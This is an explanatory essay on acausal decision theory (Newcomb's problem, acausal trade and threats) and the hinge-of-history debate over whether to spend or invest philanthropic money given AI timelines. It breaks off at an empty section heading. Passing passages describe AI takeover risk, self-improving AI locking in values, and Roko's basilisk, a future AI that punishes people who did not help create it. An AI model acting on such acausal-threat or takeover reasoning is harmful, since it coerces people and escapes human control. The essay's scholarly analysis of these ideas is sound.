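# Acausal Reasoning about Superintelligences and the Hinge of History

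## What do "hinge of history" and "acausal" mean?

A hinge of history is a period in which people have far more influence over the long-run future than people at other times. Some philosophers think we live in one. A separate literature, which grew out of decision theory, deals with acausal reasoning. This is reasoning about agents that nobody can communicate with, but whose choices may depend on predictions of our choices. These agents are often superintelligences, artificial minds far more capable than humans in nearly every field. They may exist only in the future, or so far away that no signal will ever pass between them and us.

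The two ideas have different origins and critics, but superintelligence figures in both. Its invention is one of the things that might make our time a hinge of history, and a superintelligence might predict people well enough for acausal reasoning to apply.

### Parfit's remark

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), "We live during the hinge of history." He thought scientific discovery had made the world change faster than ever before, and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings and themselves. If they acted wisely for the next few centuries, he thought, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread across the galaxy.

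*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) traces the idea to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which described the next few centuries as the most important in human history. Parfit went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, where he said it now seemed fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. In that case, he argued, only humans could found a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and the present might be the most critical part of the history of the universe, because "we could blow it, we could end it."

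MacAskill found no argument for any of this in Parfit's books and only one in the talk: a large asteroid could kill everyone while everyone lives on one planet, so the danger should fall once people have settled elsewhere. MacAskill doubts the claim and tests it with a narrower notion, influentialness, which is the expected good that one unit of resources does if spent directly at a given time. *Hinge of history*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, lists the writers Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky among those who have endorsed the claim.

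Longtermists hold that the most important feature of many actions is their effect on the long-run future. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue for this view on the grounds that future people may be enormously numerous and that a benefit or harm counts the same whenever it happens. If some periods offer far better chances than others to affect future people, a longtermist needs to know whether the present is one of those periods before deciding whether to spend money and effort now or save them for later.

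### Singletons and extrapolated wishes

According to the EA Forum's entry on superintelligence, intelligence allowed humans to build a civilisation and dominate the planet, so the arrival of much smarter agents would arguably be the most significant event in human history. It would matter even more if the first such agent had no rivals.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called the result a singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine, and it may be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom also allowed that many singletons could exist in one universe if they are too far apart for causal contact. Acausal reasoning is largely about agents separated in this way.

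A superintelligent singleton meant to serve humanity needs some account of what humanity wants, and people's stated wishes are a poor guide. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should instead act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wish we were. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of humankind as a whole and act only where they agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent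 an outcome than to steer towards one. His proposal describes a goal for an AI but gives no method for building that goal into a machine.

### Newcomb's problem

Acausal reasoning starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the choice, a predictor who has studied the person puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expects the person to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the person to take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which 99% of her past predictions were right.

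Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act that will cause the best expected results. Nothing the person does now can change what is in the opaque box. If *p* is the chance that the million is there, then taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second figure is larger whatever *p* is, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

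Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act that would give you the best news about the world. Someone who takes only one box learns that it is very probably full, so that act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who takes both learns that the same box is very probably empty, so that act is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and an evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box.

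The two rules can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these sums, one-boxing comes out ahead on the evidential calculation once her accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal (2026) therefore argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that people could stage a real Newcomb problem with present technology, using ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose.

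Logical decision theories form a third group. They treat a choice as settling the output of a procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. The group includes Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the person and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but nobody can coherently suppose that they give different answers unless one of them is faulty. Similarly, the predictor carries a model of the person's decision procedure, so when the procedure yields "one box", the model does too, to the extent that it is accurate. A logical decision theorist therefore takes one box.

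Evidential and logical theorists agree here for different reasons, but a second case, the smoking lesion problem, separates them. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and nearly always causes lung cancer. A simple evidential theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. The causal theorist smokes, and so does the functional theorist, since a lesion contains no model of anyone's decision and the correlation is merely statistical. More refined evidential theories also permit smoking, although Yudkowsky and Soares note that these theories take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

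Fifty-seven years of debate about the boxes have brought no consensus, as Neal remarks, though causal decision theory has more adherents, according to MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box while they can still influence the prediction. But they still consider it a mistake to take only one box at the moment of choice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they decide, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

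Neal sides with the causal theorists, but makes an exception that matters for arguments about superintelligence. He argues that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If that simulation is conscious, someone deliberating in front of the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, which gives a causal decision theorist an ordinary causal reason to take only that box.

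### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Newcomb's problem involves a predictor and a chooser. In the prisoner's dilemma, two choosers are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each can cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from the Alignment Forum's entry on Roko's basilisk, with the first player's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
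|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **First player defects** | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose the second player is a near-copy of the first who thinks in much the same way, and both players know this.

The causal theorist treats the other player's choice as fixed. Defecting brings 15 instead of 10 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so it is better either way. Two causal theorists therefore both defect and get 1 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperation as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign of what the other player will do but cannot cause it.

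The evidential theorist's decision depends on how likely the two choices are to match. Call that chance *m*, and assume it is the same whether the first player cooperates or defects. Cooperating is then worth 10*m*, because the player gets 10 if the other matches and 0 otherwise. Defecting is worth 1*m* + 15(1 − *m*), or 15 − 14*m*. Cooperating is therefore better when *m* is greater than 15/24, or 62.5%. At 90%, cooperating is worth 9 and defecting is worth 2.4. At 50%, one choice carries no information about the other. Cooperating is then worth 5 and defecting is worth 8, so the evidential theorist defects too.

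Two players don't need to be very similar to match 62.5% of the time. If the other player has a one-in-four chance of running exactly the same procedure, and otherwise tosses a coin, the chance of a match is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 62.5%. The logical theorist reaches the same break-even point in this example, because the shared procedure accounts for all of the correlation. Against a perfect copy, the logical theorist's reasoning is shorter, because the procedure has one output, both players will act on it, and 10 is better than 1. The two approaches differ when players tend to match for some other reason, such as a common temperament that plays no part in their reasoning, because a simple evidential theorist counts that correlation and a logical theorist doesn't.

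### Trade without contact

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the term "superrationality" for cooperation among players who expect one another to reason alike. Acausal trade extends the idea to agents who are not alike at all. LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, an entry on the community blog where much of this discussion took place, describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists.

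*The Hour I First Believed*, a half-serious Slate Star Codex essay, gives an example of how this could work. One superintelligence wants to protect all sentient beings. Another, in a different universe, wants as many paperclips as possible, and its plans would destroy a small civilisation. Neither can reach the other, but each can work out from first principles that minds with the other's goals probably exist, and how such minds would decide. Suppose the protector turns an uninhabited star into paperclips if, and only if, it predicts that the paperclip-maker will spare the civilisation. Suppose also that the paperclip-maker spares the civilisation if, and only if, it predicts that the protector will make those paperclips. Then both get something they value while giving up fairly little.

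If the paperclip-maker spares the civilisation, it gives up the paperclips it could have made from the civilisation's planet, but it raises the probability that a protector somewhere is turning a star into paperclips. Sparing the civilisation yields more paperclips on average if this rise in probability, multiplied by the number of paperclips from the star, exceeds the number given up. If the star yields a hundred times as many paperclips as the planet would have, any rise above one percentage point is enough. Doubts about whether the protector exists, or predicts well, make the rise smaller.

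The paperclip-maker could try to cheat by accepting the star and destroying the civilisation anyway, but according to LessWrong, a good enough predictor would foresee this and withhold the paperclips. This answer depends on how reliable the prediction is, and it assumes that both parties reject causal decision theory in its usual form. An agent who follows that theory would see that sparing the civilisation cannot cause any paperclips to be made elsewhere, and would refuse the trade. Finding a partner is also difficult. The LessWrong entry concedes that agents with complicated goals may be unable to conclude that any particular partner has a meaningful chance of existing, and would have to spread their favours among possible partners according to probability.

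### Offers and threats

If predictions can support a trade, they might also support a threat. To tell the two apart, we compare each with what the target would have got if the other party had ignored it. Suppose that baseline is worth 5 to the target. Then "7 if you comply, 5 if you refuse" is an offer, while "3 if you comply, 0 if you refuse" is a threat. The target does better by complying in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by its incentive at the moment of choice. But the threat leaves the target worse off than if it had been ignored, whether or not it complies.

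The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a test of this kind, the "subtraction baseline". He was arguing against Nozick, who had compared proposals with the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Frankfurt's counterexample of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than they normally are, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer.

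*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds that ordinary bargaining is full of threats to walk away. Walking away returns both sides to the baseline, whereas an extorter who follows through pushes the victim below it, at some loss to themselves. The post also shows how people can disagree about the baseline. In the Cuban missile crisis, Americans took it to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be any country's freedom to station missiles in allied countries, as the United States was doing in Turkey.

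In acausal cases the agents never make contact, so "ignored" needs a different definition. The natural one is whatever the distant agent would have done if predictions about the target had not affected its choice. The paperclip-maker would have destroyed the civilisation for its raw materials whether or not any protector existed, so a bargain to spare it is an offer. If the paperclip-maker had no use for the planet, and adopted a policy of destroying civilisations only because protectors would make concessions to prevent that, the same bargain would be an acausal threat. An acausal threat is a policy of harming those who do not comply, meant to work only because they predict it. Writers also call this acausal blackmail or extortion. The best-known case is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who imagined it and did not help to create it.

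The choosers in these examples could be anyone. If the hinge of history claim is true, though, some people's actions affect the long-run future far more than others', and a distant or future mind might care a great deal about what those people choose. That could make them more attractive targets for threats or more likely to be simulated, and it could also give them something to offer in a trade. This raises the question of how acausal reasoning changes when the reasoner has unusual influence.

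## Is ours an unusually influential time, and should we spend now?

If we live at a hinge of history, we have a strong reason to spend our money now. If we don't, we may do more good by investing it and leaving it to people who will have better opportunities. MacAskill designed his measure, influentialness, to help with this choice.

### What influentialness measures

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) studied how donors who care about the distant future should time their spending. In Trammell's basic model, as MacAskill describes it, the good a donor does at a given time depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly the benefit of extra money falls off, and how good the opportunities are. MacAskill calls the quality of the opportunities "influentialness".

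MacAskill applies the measure to individuals as well as to periods, because not everyone can take the same opportunities. A farmer in the Central African Republic, for example, may be unable to act on the best opportunities available today.

How influential people are, in MacAskill's sense, depends on what they could do, whether or not they do it. He would count someone as highly influential if they knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do and could have discouraged him from entering politics, even if they chose not to. But people can only use an opportunity they know about. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future of humanity, but had no way of finding this out, lived at a pivotal time without being influential.

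This gives us a reason to hand money to people who will know more than we do. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing well today, a successor would have an 80% chance, and a good choice is worth 1 while a bad one is worth nothing. The donor should pass the money on unless doing so loses more than 0.2 in expected value. Better options matter in the same way. If our best option is worth 1, and a successor's is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, the successor's expected value is 1.25 and we should wait. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65 and we should spend now.

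The measure leaves out investment. Otherwise earlier generations would always seem better placed than later ones, since they could invest their money and pass on a larger sum.

### The arithmetic of waiting

At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If twice as much money always does twice as much good, spending now beats waiting 200 years only if the present is more than 17,000 times as influential. And 200 years is a short delay for a civilisation that might last billions. MacAskill therefore thinks longtermists should lean towards investing unless they have evidence that the present is special.

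But twice as much money doesn't usually do twice as much good, because donors fund the best projects first. Trammell's model represents this with a number, *η*. When *η* is between 0 and 1, the good a donor does by spending *x* is proportional to *x*^(1 − *η*). At *η* = 0.5, four times as much money does twice as much good, so a fund that has grown 17,000-fold does only about 130 times as much good.

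Donors can also lose the fund. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an EA Forum post, considers three ways this could happen. A catastrophe could end civilisation, a government could seize the money, or the people in charge could drift away from the donor's values. The post cites an estimate that a nation has a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist each year. A fund with the same yearly risk has a 37% chance of lasting 200 years. If the yearly risk is 2%, the chance of lasting that long is below 2%.

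The table shows how many times as influential the present must be for spending everything now to match spending everything in 200 years, at a 5% return.

| Yearly chance of losing the fund | Constant returns to giving (*η* = 0) | Diminishing returns (*η* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17,300 | 130 |
| 0.5% | 6,350 | 48 |
| 2% | 304 | 2.3 |
| 4% | 4.9 | 0.04 |

Modest changes in the assumptions therefore determine whether donors should spend now. Under the assumptions in the bottom right cell, they should do so even if their opportunities are twenty times worse than those people will have in 200 years.

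With diminishing returns, it is usually better to spread the money over many years than to spend it all at once. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula for the best share of the fund to spend each year, (*rη* − *r* + *δ*)/*η*. Here *r* is the investment return and *δ* is the yearly rate at which the donor discounts the future, which we can treat as the yearly chance of losing the fund. At a 5% return and a 1% risk, the best share is 1% when *η* is 1 and 3% when *η* is 2. When *η* is 0.5, the formula gives a negative number, so it is always better to wait longer. The formula assumes constant influentialness, but a steady decline has the same effect as a higher risk of loss. If opportunities get worse by 2% a year, *δ* rises from 1% to 3%, and the best shares rise to 3% and 4%. Even a donor with an *η* of 0.5 should then spend 1% a year.

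Trammell found that a patient donor who shares a cause with less patient ones often does best to spend nothing until their own fund has grown large, because the others already pay for near-term work. The relative gain from waiting is greatest for donors who start with a tiny share of the cause's funding. Trammell concluded that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

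The rest of the world also gets richer while a fund grows. If investments return one percentage point more than the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of that economy rises only sevenfold in 200 years. For a donor who wants to sway elections or outbid a rival, this increase in share may be more relevant than the fund's 17,000-fold growth.

### Time of Perils and Value Lock-In

Why might the present be hundreds or thousands of times as influential as later periods? MacAskill knows of two worldviews that could support this.

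One view is called the Time of Perils, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself, and engineered pathogens may soon add to that power. On this view, within a few centuries people will either become wise enough to control such technologies or spread to other planets, so that no single disaster could reach everyone.

The view depends on the danger falling afterwards. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, for ever. Civilisation can then expect to survive nine more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would add only one. But if the risk falls to 0.001% a century after this one, removing this century's risk adds 10,000 centuries on average. People also have to be able to reduce the danger, because otherwise a time of perils gives them no reason to spend.

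The Value Lock-In view, which MacAskill associates most closely with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that we will soon invent a technology that lets those in charge keep their values in force indefinitely. The leading candidate is an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, until, perhaps within days or weeks, it was more capable than all of humanity combined. It could then use the resources of the accessible universe to serve the preferences of the people who controlled it, or its own goals if nobody did. On this view, a chart of influentialness over time would be close to flat for most of history and the whole of the future, with a single spike around now.

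### How low should the prior be?

MacAskill tests a version of the hinge claim in which we are among the most influential people ever, say the top million, in a civilisation that will one day contain an astronomical number of people. He begins with this claim's prior probability, the probability we should give it before looking at the particular evidence.

He sets this prior using the self-sampling assumption, the rule that we should reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a resident should start with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among its hundred funniest. If humans settle one in a thousand of the Milky Way's stars, with as many people around each as on Earth, a trillion trillion people may still be to come. The chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being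 dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. Some decision theorists use a similar idea, the "leverage penalty", against people who claim to offer enormous stakes.

Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. We measure its strength with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial just reaching the usual threshold of statistical significance has a factor of around 3, and that 100 counts as "decisive". He doubts that informal arguments about future technologies, which few outsiders have examined closely, could provide a factor near 10 million.

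He also calls the hinge claim "fishy", which is different from unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that would explain the order much better. Likewise, if our reasoning puts us at the most important moment in history, flawed reasoning may be the better explanation. We notice the dramas of our own era more easily than those of others, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to conclude that the danger is large. In ancient China, the Qin statesman Li Si also called his time "the one moment in 10,000 ages" when he urged his king to conquer the rival states.

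MacAskill first made this case in a 2019 EA Forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He put his credence in the hinge claim between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that Parfit was making a different claim from MacAskill's. For Parfit, the next few centuries matter so much because humanity might not survive them, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that it will. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity was going to last, so reducing the risk of extinction this century would not be urgent.

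Mogensen suggests replacing MacAskill's assumption with a weaker one, that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. The prior then becomes much less extreme. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. Under the self-sampling assumption, the prior is the average of 1/*N*. Small values of *N* dominate this average, so it can be much larger than one divided by the average of *N*, which would be tiny. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, this case alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700 to the prior. That is about one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

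This makes MacAskill's largest numbers much less persuasive, but one in 77,000 is still low, and raising it to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 8,500. Almost all of the increase also comes from the case in which nobody follows us, where we are among the most influential people from now on only because there are no later people to compare us with. The prior that we are unusually influential *if* civilisation survives is as low as before. MacAskill thinks Parfit would have accepted the hinge claim in this conditional form.

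The philosopher Toby Ord replied under the 2019 post that the prior should give earlier periods more weight instead of being uniform. Lock-in and extinction can each happen only once, he argued, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. Ord starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* periods a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. He prefers a variant that gives 1/(2*n* + 2).

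*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is roughly one in 2,000 or one in 4,000. But Ord thinks we should count human lives instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by that measure the chance rises to 5%, or 2.5% on his preferred variant. Ordinary evidence could raise it above 10%. Someone who is unsure which prior to use, but gives Ord's even modest weight, also gets a chance far above MacAskill's figure.

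MacAskill answered that such a rule gives absurd results elsewhere. The first person would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person of all time, even knowing that billions would follow. If there were only three people, their chances of being the strongest would be 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4 rather than 1, although one of them has to be the strongest. The result also depends on whether we start counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the industrial revolution. Laplace's rule also makes the past look improbable, since it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of 2,000 centuries passing without the event.

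Much of this disagreement arises because Ord and MacAskill are asking different questions. Ord's rule concerns whether a decisive event happens soon, while MacAskill's concerns how we rank among all people. A decisive event could happen this century without our being able to do much about it, so Ord's 5% is not a 5% chance that we are unusually influential. However, influence over the future differs from strength or humour because there are good reasons to expect people who live early to have more of it. MacAskill accepts some of those reasons but treats them as evidence to weigh after setting the prior. As long as we count them, it matters little whether we include them in the prior or in the evidence.

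The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that if civilisation has a long future, we already know that we are early in it, which is itself astronomically unlikely on MacAskill's assumptions. If about a tenth of everyone who has lived so far is alive today, then living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. So anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we are influential should demand almost as much that we are early. Shlegeris thinks that taking the prior seriously should lead us to doubt that we are early humans, but not that early humans are influential. If we are not early, then either the future is short or we live in a simulation.

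He adds that the same prior counts against investing. Someone whose savings can grow for thousands of years has far better opportunities to do good than almost anyone who will ever live, which is also an extraordinary position. MacAskill's definition avoids a contradiction by excluding investment. But someone who rejects the hinge claim because nobody should expect to be so special needs to explain why they can still rely on compound interest.

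### Has influence been growing?

MacAskill's other argument against the hinge claim is that people in the future will be more influential than we are. He says people have become more influential over time mainly because they know more, and knowledge should keep growing. This argument does not depend on the choice of prior.

MacAskill compares us with well-educated Europeans of 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw generated mice. They had no idea how long the future might be, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. They also celebrated torture and thought slavery was natural, so even a generous donor of the time might have used money badly. People in 1970 knew more, but scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers hardly studied the ethics of future populations before Parfit's 1984 book. We presumably have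 gaps in our knowledge too, and MacAskill mentions how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value and how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse.

Taken too far, the argument would imply that every generation should wait for a wiser one. MacAskill replies that knowledge will eventually grow more slowly, and that each generation that waits has less future left to affect. At some point the loss from waiting exceeds the gain.

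Mogensen finds it surprising that later people could have more influence, because earlier people can affect later ones but not the other way round. The explanation has to lie in MacAskill's definition of influentialness, which Mogensen thinks is unclear in several places. MacAskill says that we should use our own probabilities to judge how much good past people could have done, yet he counts their ignorance against them. He also defines influentialness by what people *can* do, while a bad morality limits only what they are likely to do. Mogensen suggests asking what past people would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and then using our beliefs to judge how well it would have turned out.

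He sees no such easy fix for the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment, but seems to count attempts to change a society's values as spending. It is unclear whether money spent on recruiting altruists, or efforts to give existing altruists more power, would count as investment. If we defined investing as using resources for some distant benefit, everything longtermists want to do with their resources would be investing, and they would have no spending to compare it with.

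Even with a clear definition of influentialness, we could not tell from the trend whether to wait. Suppose that a unit of direct spending did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 now, and that investing has always done as much good as spending. Influentialness has then risen a hundredfold, but a donor today should be indifferent between spending and investing. The choice depends on the difference in how much good each does, and MacAskill offers no history of that difference.

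This seems to me the most damaging of Mogensen's objections, because MacAskill chose his definition for its bearing on that decision. Still, much of the inductive argument holds in a more modest form. If we expect to learn something specific and important in the next twenty years, we have a reason to keep some money until then, whatever has happened since 1600. Shlegeris accepts this for AI, since researchers can probably do more useful work once they are closer to building the most dangerous systems. But preparing for an event a few decades away is very different from saving for thousands of years with no event in mind. He also points out that the upward trend can't last if part of it comes from rising danger, because a civilisation with ever-growing risks would not have a long future.

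### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill grants that two features of the present count in favour of the hinge claim.

One argument that our time is unusually influential is that everyone still lives on a single planet. A single disaster could therefore kill everyone, any given sum is a larger share of all resources than it would be in a larger civilisation, and people can reach almost anyone else within seconds. In a civilisation spread across the galaxy, a message could take 100,000 years to arrive. MacAskill thinks this should raise our estimate of how influential our time is a good deal, but he doubts that moving to other planets would make people much safer. The yearly chance of a major asteroid strike is about one in a hundred million. Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with almost two thirds of it from misaligned superintelligence.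 A hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars. Humanity may also stay in the solar system for tens of thousands of years, so this argument doesn't favour our century over the next hundred centuries.

The other feature is economic growth, which MacAskill considers the best argument for the hinge claim. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would produce 10^19 times today's entire world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast therefore can't last long, and while it lasts we develop new technologies quickly, including any that could decide the future. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the same 10,000 years as our lives.

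Again, this doesn't single out the present century. MacAskill adds that fast change makes it harder for longtermists to carry out long-term plans, which would otherwise be their main advantage over people who care only about the near term.

Holden Karnofsky's *Most important century* extends the growth argument. If growth accelerates again, as it has before, people could approach the limits of technology this century. Karnofsky proposes AI as the cause of this acceleration. Most of the critical inventions would then arrive within decades instead of being scattered over millennia, which would fill the gap in MacAskill's version. However, the case for the hinge claim then also depends on a forecast about AI.

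### How MacAskill's view changed

By 2025 MacAskill took the forecast seriously himself. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that human-level AI might arrive within three to five years. He said an intelligence explosion could follow soon after, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and its capabilities increase very rapidly. He had moved to Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for such an explosion.

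He described his earlier scepticism as an "outside view", which treats our time as typical and expects past trends to continue. The alternative is to work out how a particular process operates and follow the reasoning where it leads. Since writing the article, he had informally tracked which approach predicted better. People who reasoned the second way had made good predictions about the spread of COVID, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years should be special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

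A good record of judging which developments will matter weakens MacAskill's charge of fishiness, which relied on the claim that people are bad at such judgements. But the record is informal, as he admitted, and a few striking successes are easy to remember. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, did not share many of his new views. And good forecasts of AI progress don't show how much one person's money can do about it.

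### Could AI lock in values?

The lock-in view is right only if some person, group or AI gains enough power to determine the future and then keeps the same values in force. People disagree about both steps.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected that an AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. If improvement takes years, rivals may keep pace and governments will have time to respond. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives rough estimates for different timelines. MacAskill put the chance that some country gains a decisive advantage over all others at 90% if AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, but at 60% if that takes until 2045. Setting aside takeover by an AI, he and Taylor put the chance that fewer than twenty people end up controlling nearly all of the world's resources at between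 13% and 25%, depending on the author and the date.

Rulers have found it hard to make their values last. The Qin dynasty that Li Si served collapsed about fifteen years after it unified China. Rulers die, their heirs want other things, and subjects rebel. An AI would avoid some of these problems because it needn't age and could check copies of itself against the original. A singleton, in Bostrom's sense of a single agency with no rivals, could also prevent rebellion. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined "one dominant age" that resists its predecessors and controls everyone who comes later. But nobody yet knows how to give an AI goals that would survive repeated changes to its own design. Several powerful AIs might also have to compromise, and the people controlling an AI might prefer to leave later generations free to change their minds.

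MacAskill pointed out in his chapter that anyone who can't believe that we are among the most influential people ever must also reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story. Conversely, direct evidence that AI will soon be able to lock in values is evidence that the low prior on our being so influential is misleading.

If human-level AI arrives as early as MacAskill thought in 2025 that it could, and superintelligence soon follows, money that donors put in a fund to be spent in 200 years may come too late.

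### Which timelines give the most leverage?

Even people who accept that AI is the decisive event have to choose which scenario to prepare for. One common argument is that they should act as if AI will arrive very soon, because in that case the danger will be greater and fewer people will be working on the problem. MacAskill and Taylor argue in the January 2026 note that this leaves out half of the calculation. They compare scenarios in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and ask how much good a given effort would do in each. They call this leverage and treat it separately from each scenario's probability.

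For efforts to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. To compare future values, the authors estimated the chances of avoiding other failures, such as extreme concentration of power, a global catastrophe, or leaders with bad values. The figures below are the products of these chances, and a value of 1 would mean that none of these failures occurs.

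| AI can do all AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both give the highest value to the 2035 scenario. In the 2027 scenario, they worry more that a few people will seize power while institutions are unprepared. They think China is more likely to lead in the 2045 scenario, and they expect that to be worse for the future. On Taylor's figures, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 points. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is about 1.5 points.

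Forethought's note suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately may pass this test, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if time is short. Donors probably don't pass it, since nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, do good only if humanity avoids a takeover. The note suggests that humanity is more likely to avoid one on longer timelines, so it tentatively recommends that people doing this work plan for ten years or more.

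These estimates are not robust. MacAskill's are roughly a quarter of Taylor's, mostly because he gives a 16% to 20% chance that people with good enough values hold power in the first two scenarios, while she gives 57% to 65%. They say that on another day they might have found the future most valuable on the shortest timeline. They also argue that preventing a takeover is worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well, a point that depends less on the exact estimates.

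The old question of whether to invest also arises over a shorter period. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss whether donors should save most of their money to spend during the intelligence explosion. Someone who expects transformative AI might also expect investments to grow tenfold or even a hundredfold, which would take about 47 or 94 years at 5% a year. AI workers could then remove the staff shortages that make it hard for charities to expand. A donor could pay them to work on defences against engineered pathogens or on neglected questions in ethics.

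Waiting could still go wrong. New money may crowd out money saved earlier, and donors' values may drift unless they give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation. The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors. MacAskill himself worries that people may learn to give money away well only through trial and error, which no amount of AI labour would speed up.

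## Does influence over distant agents make the present matter more?

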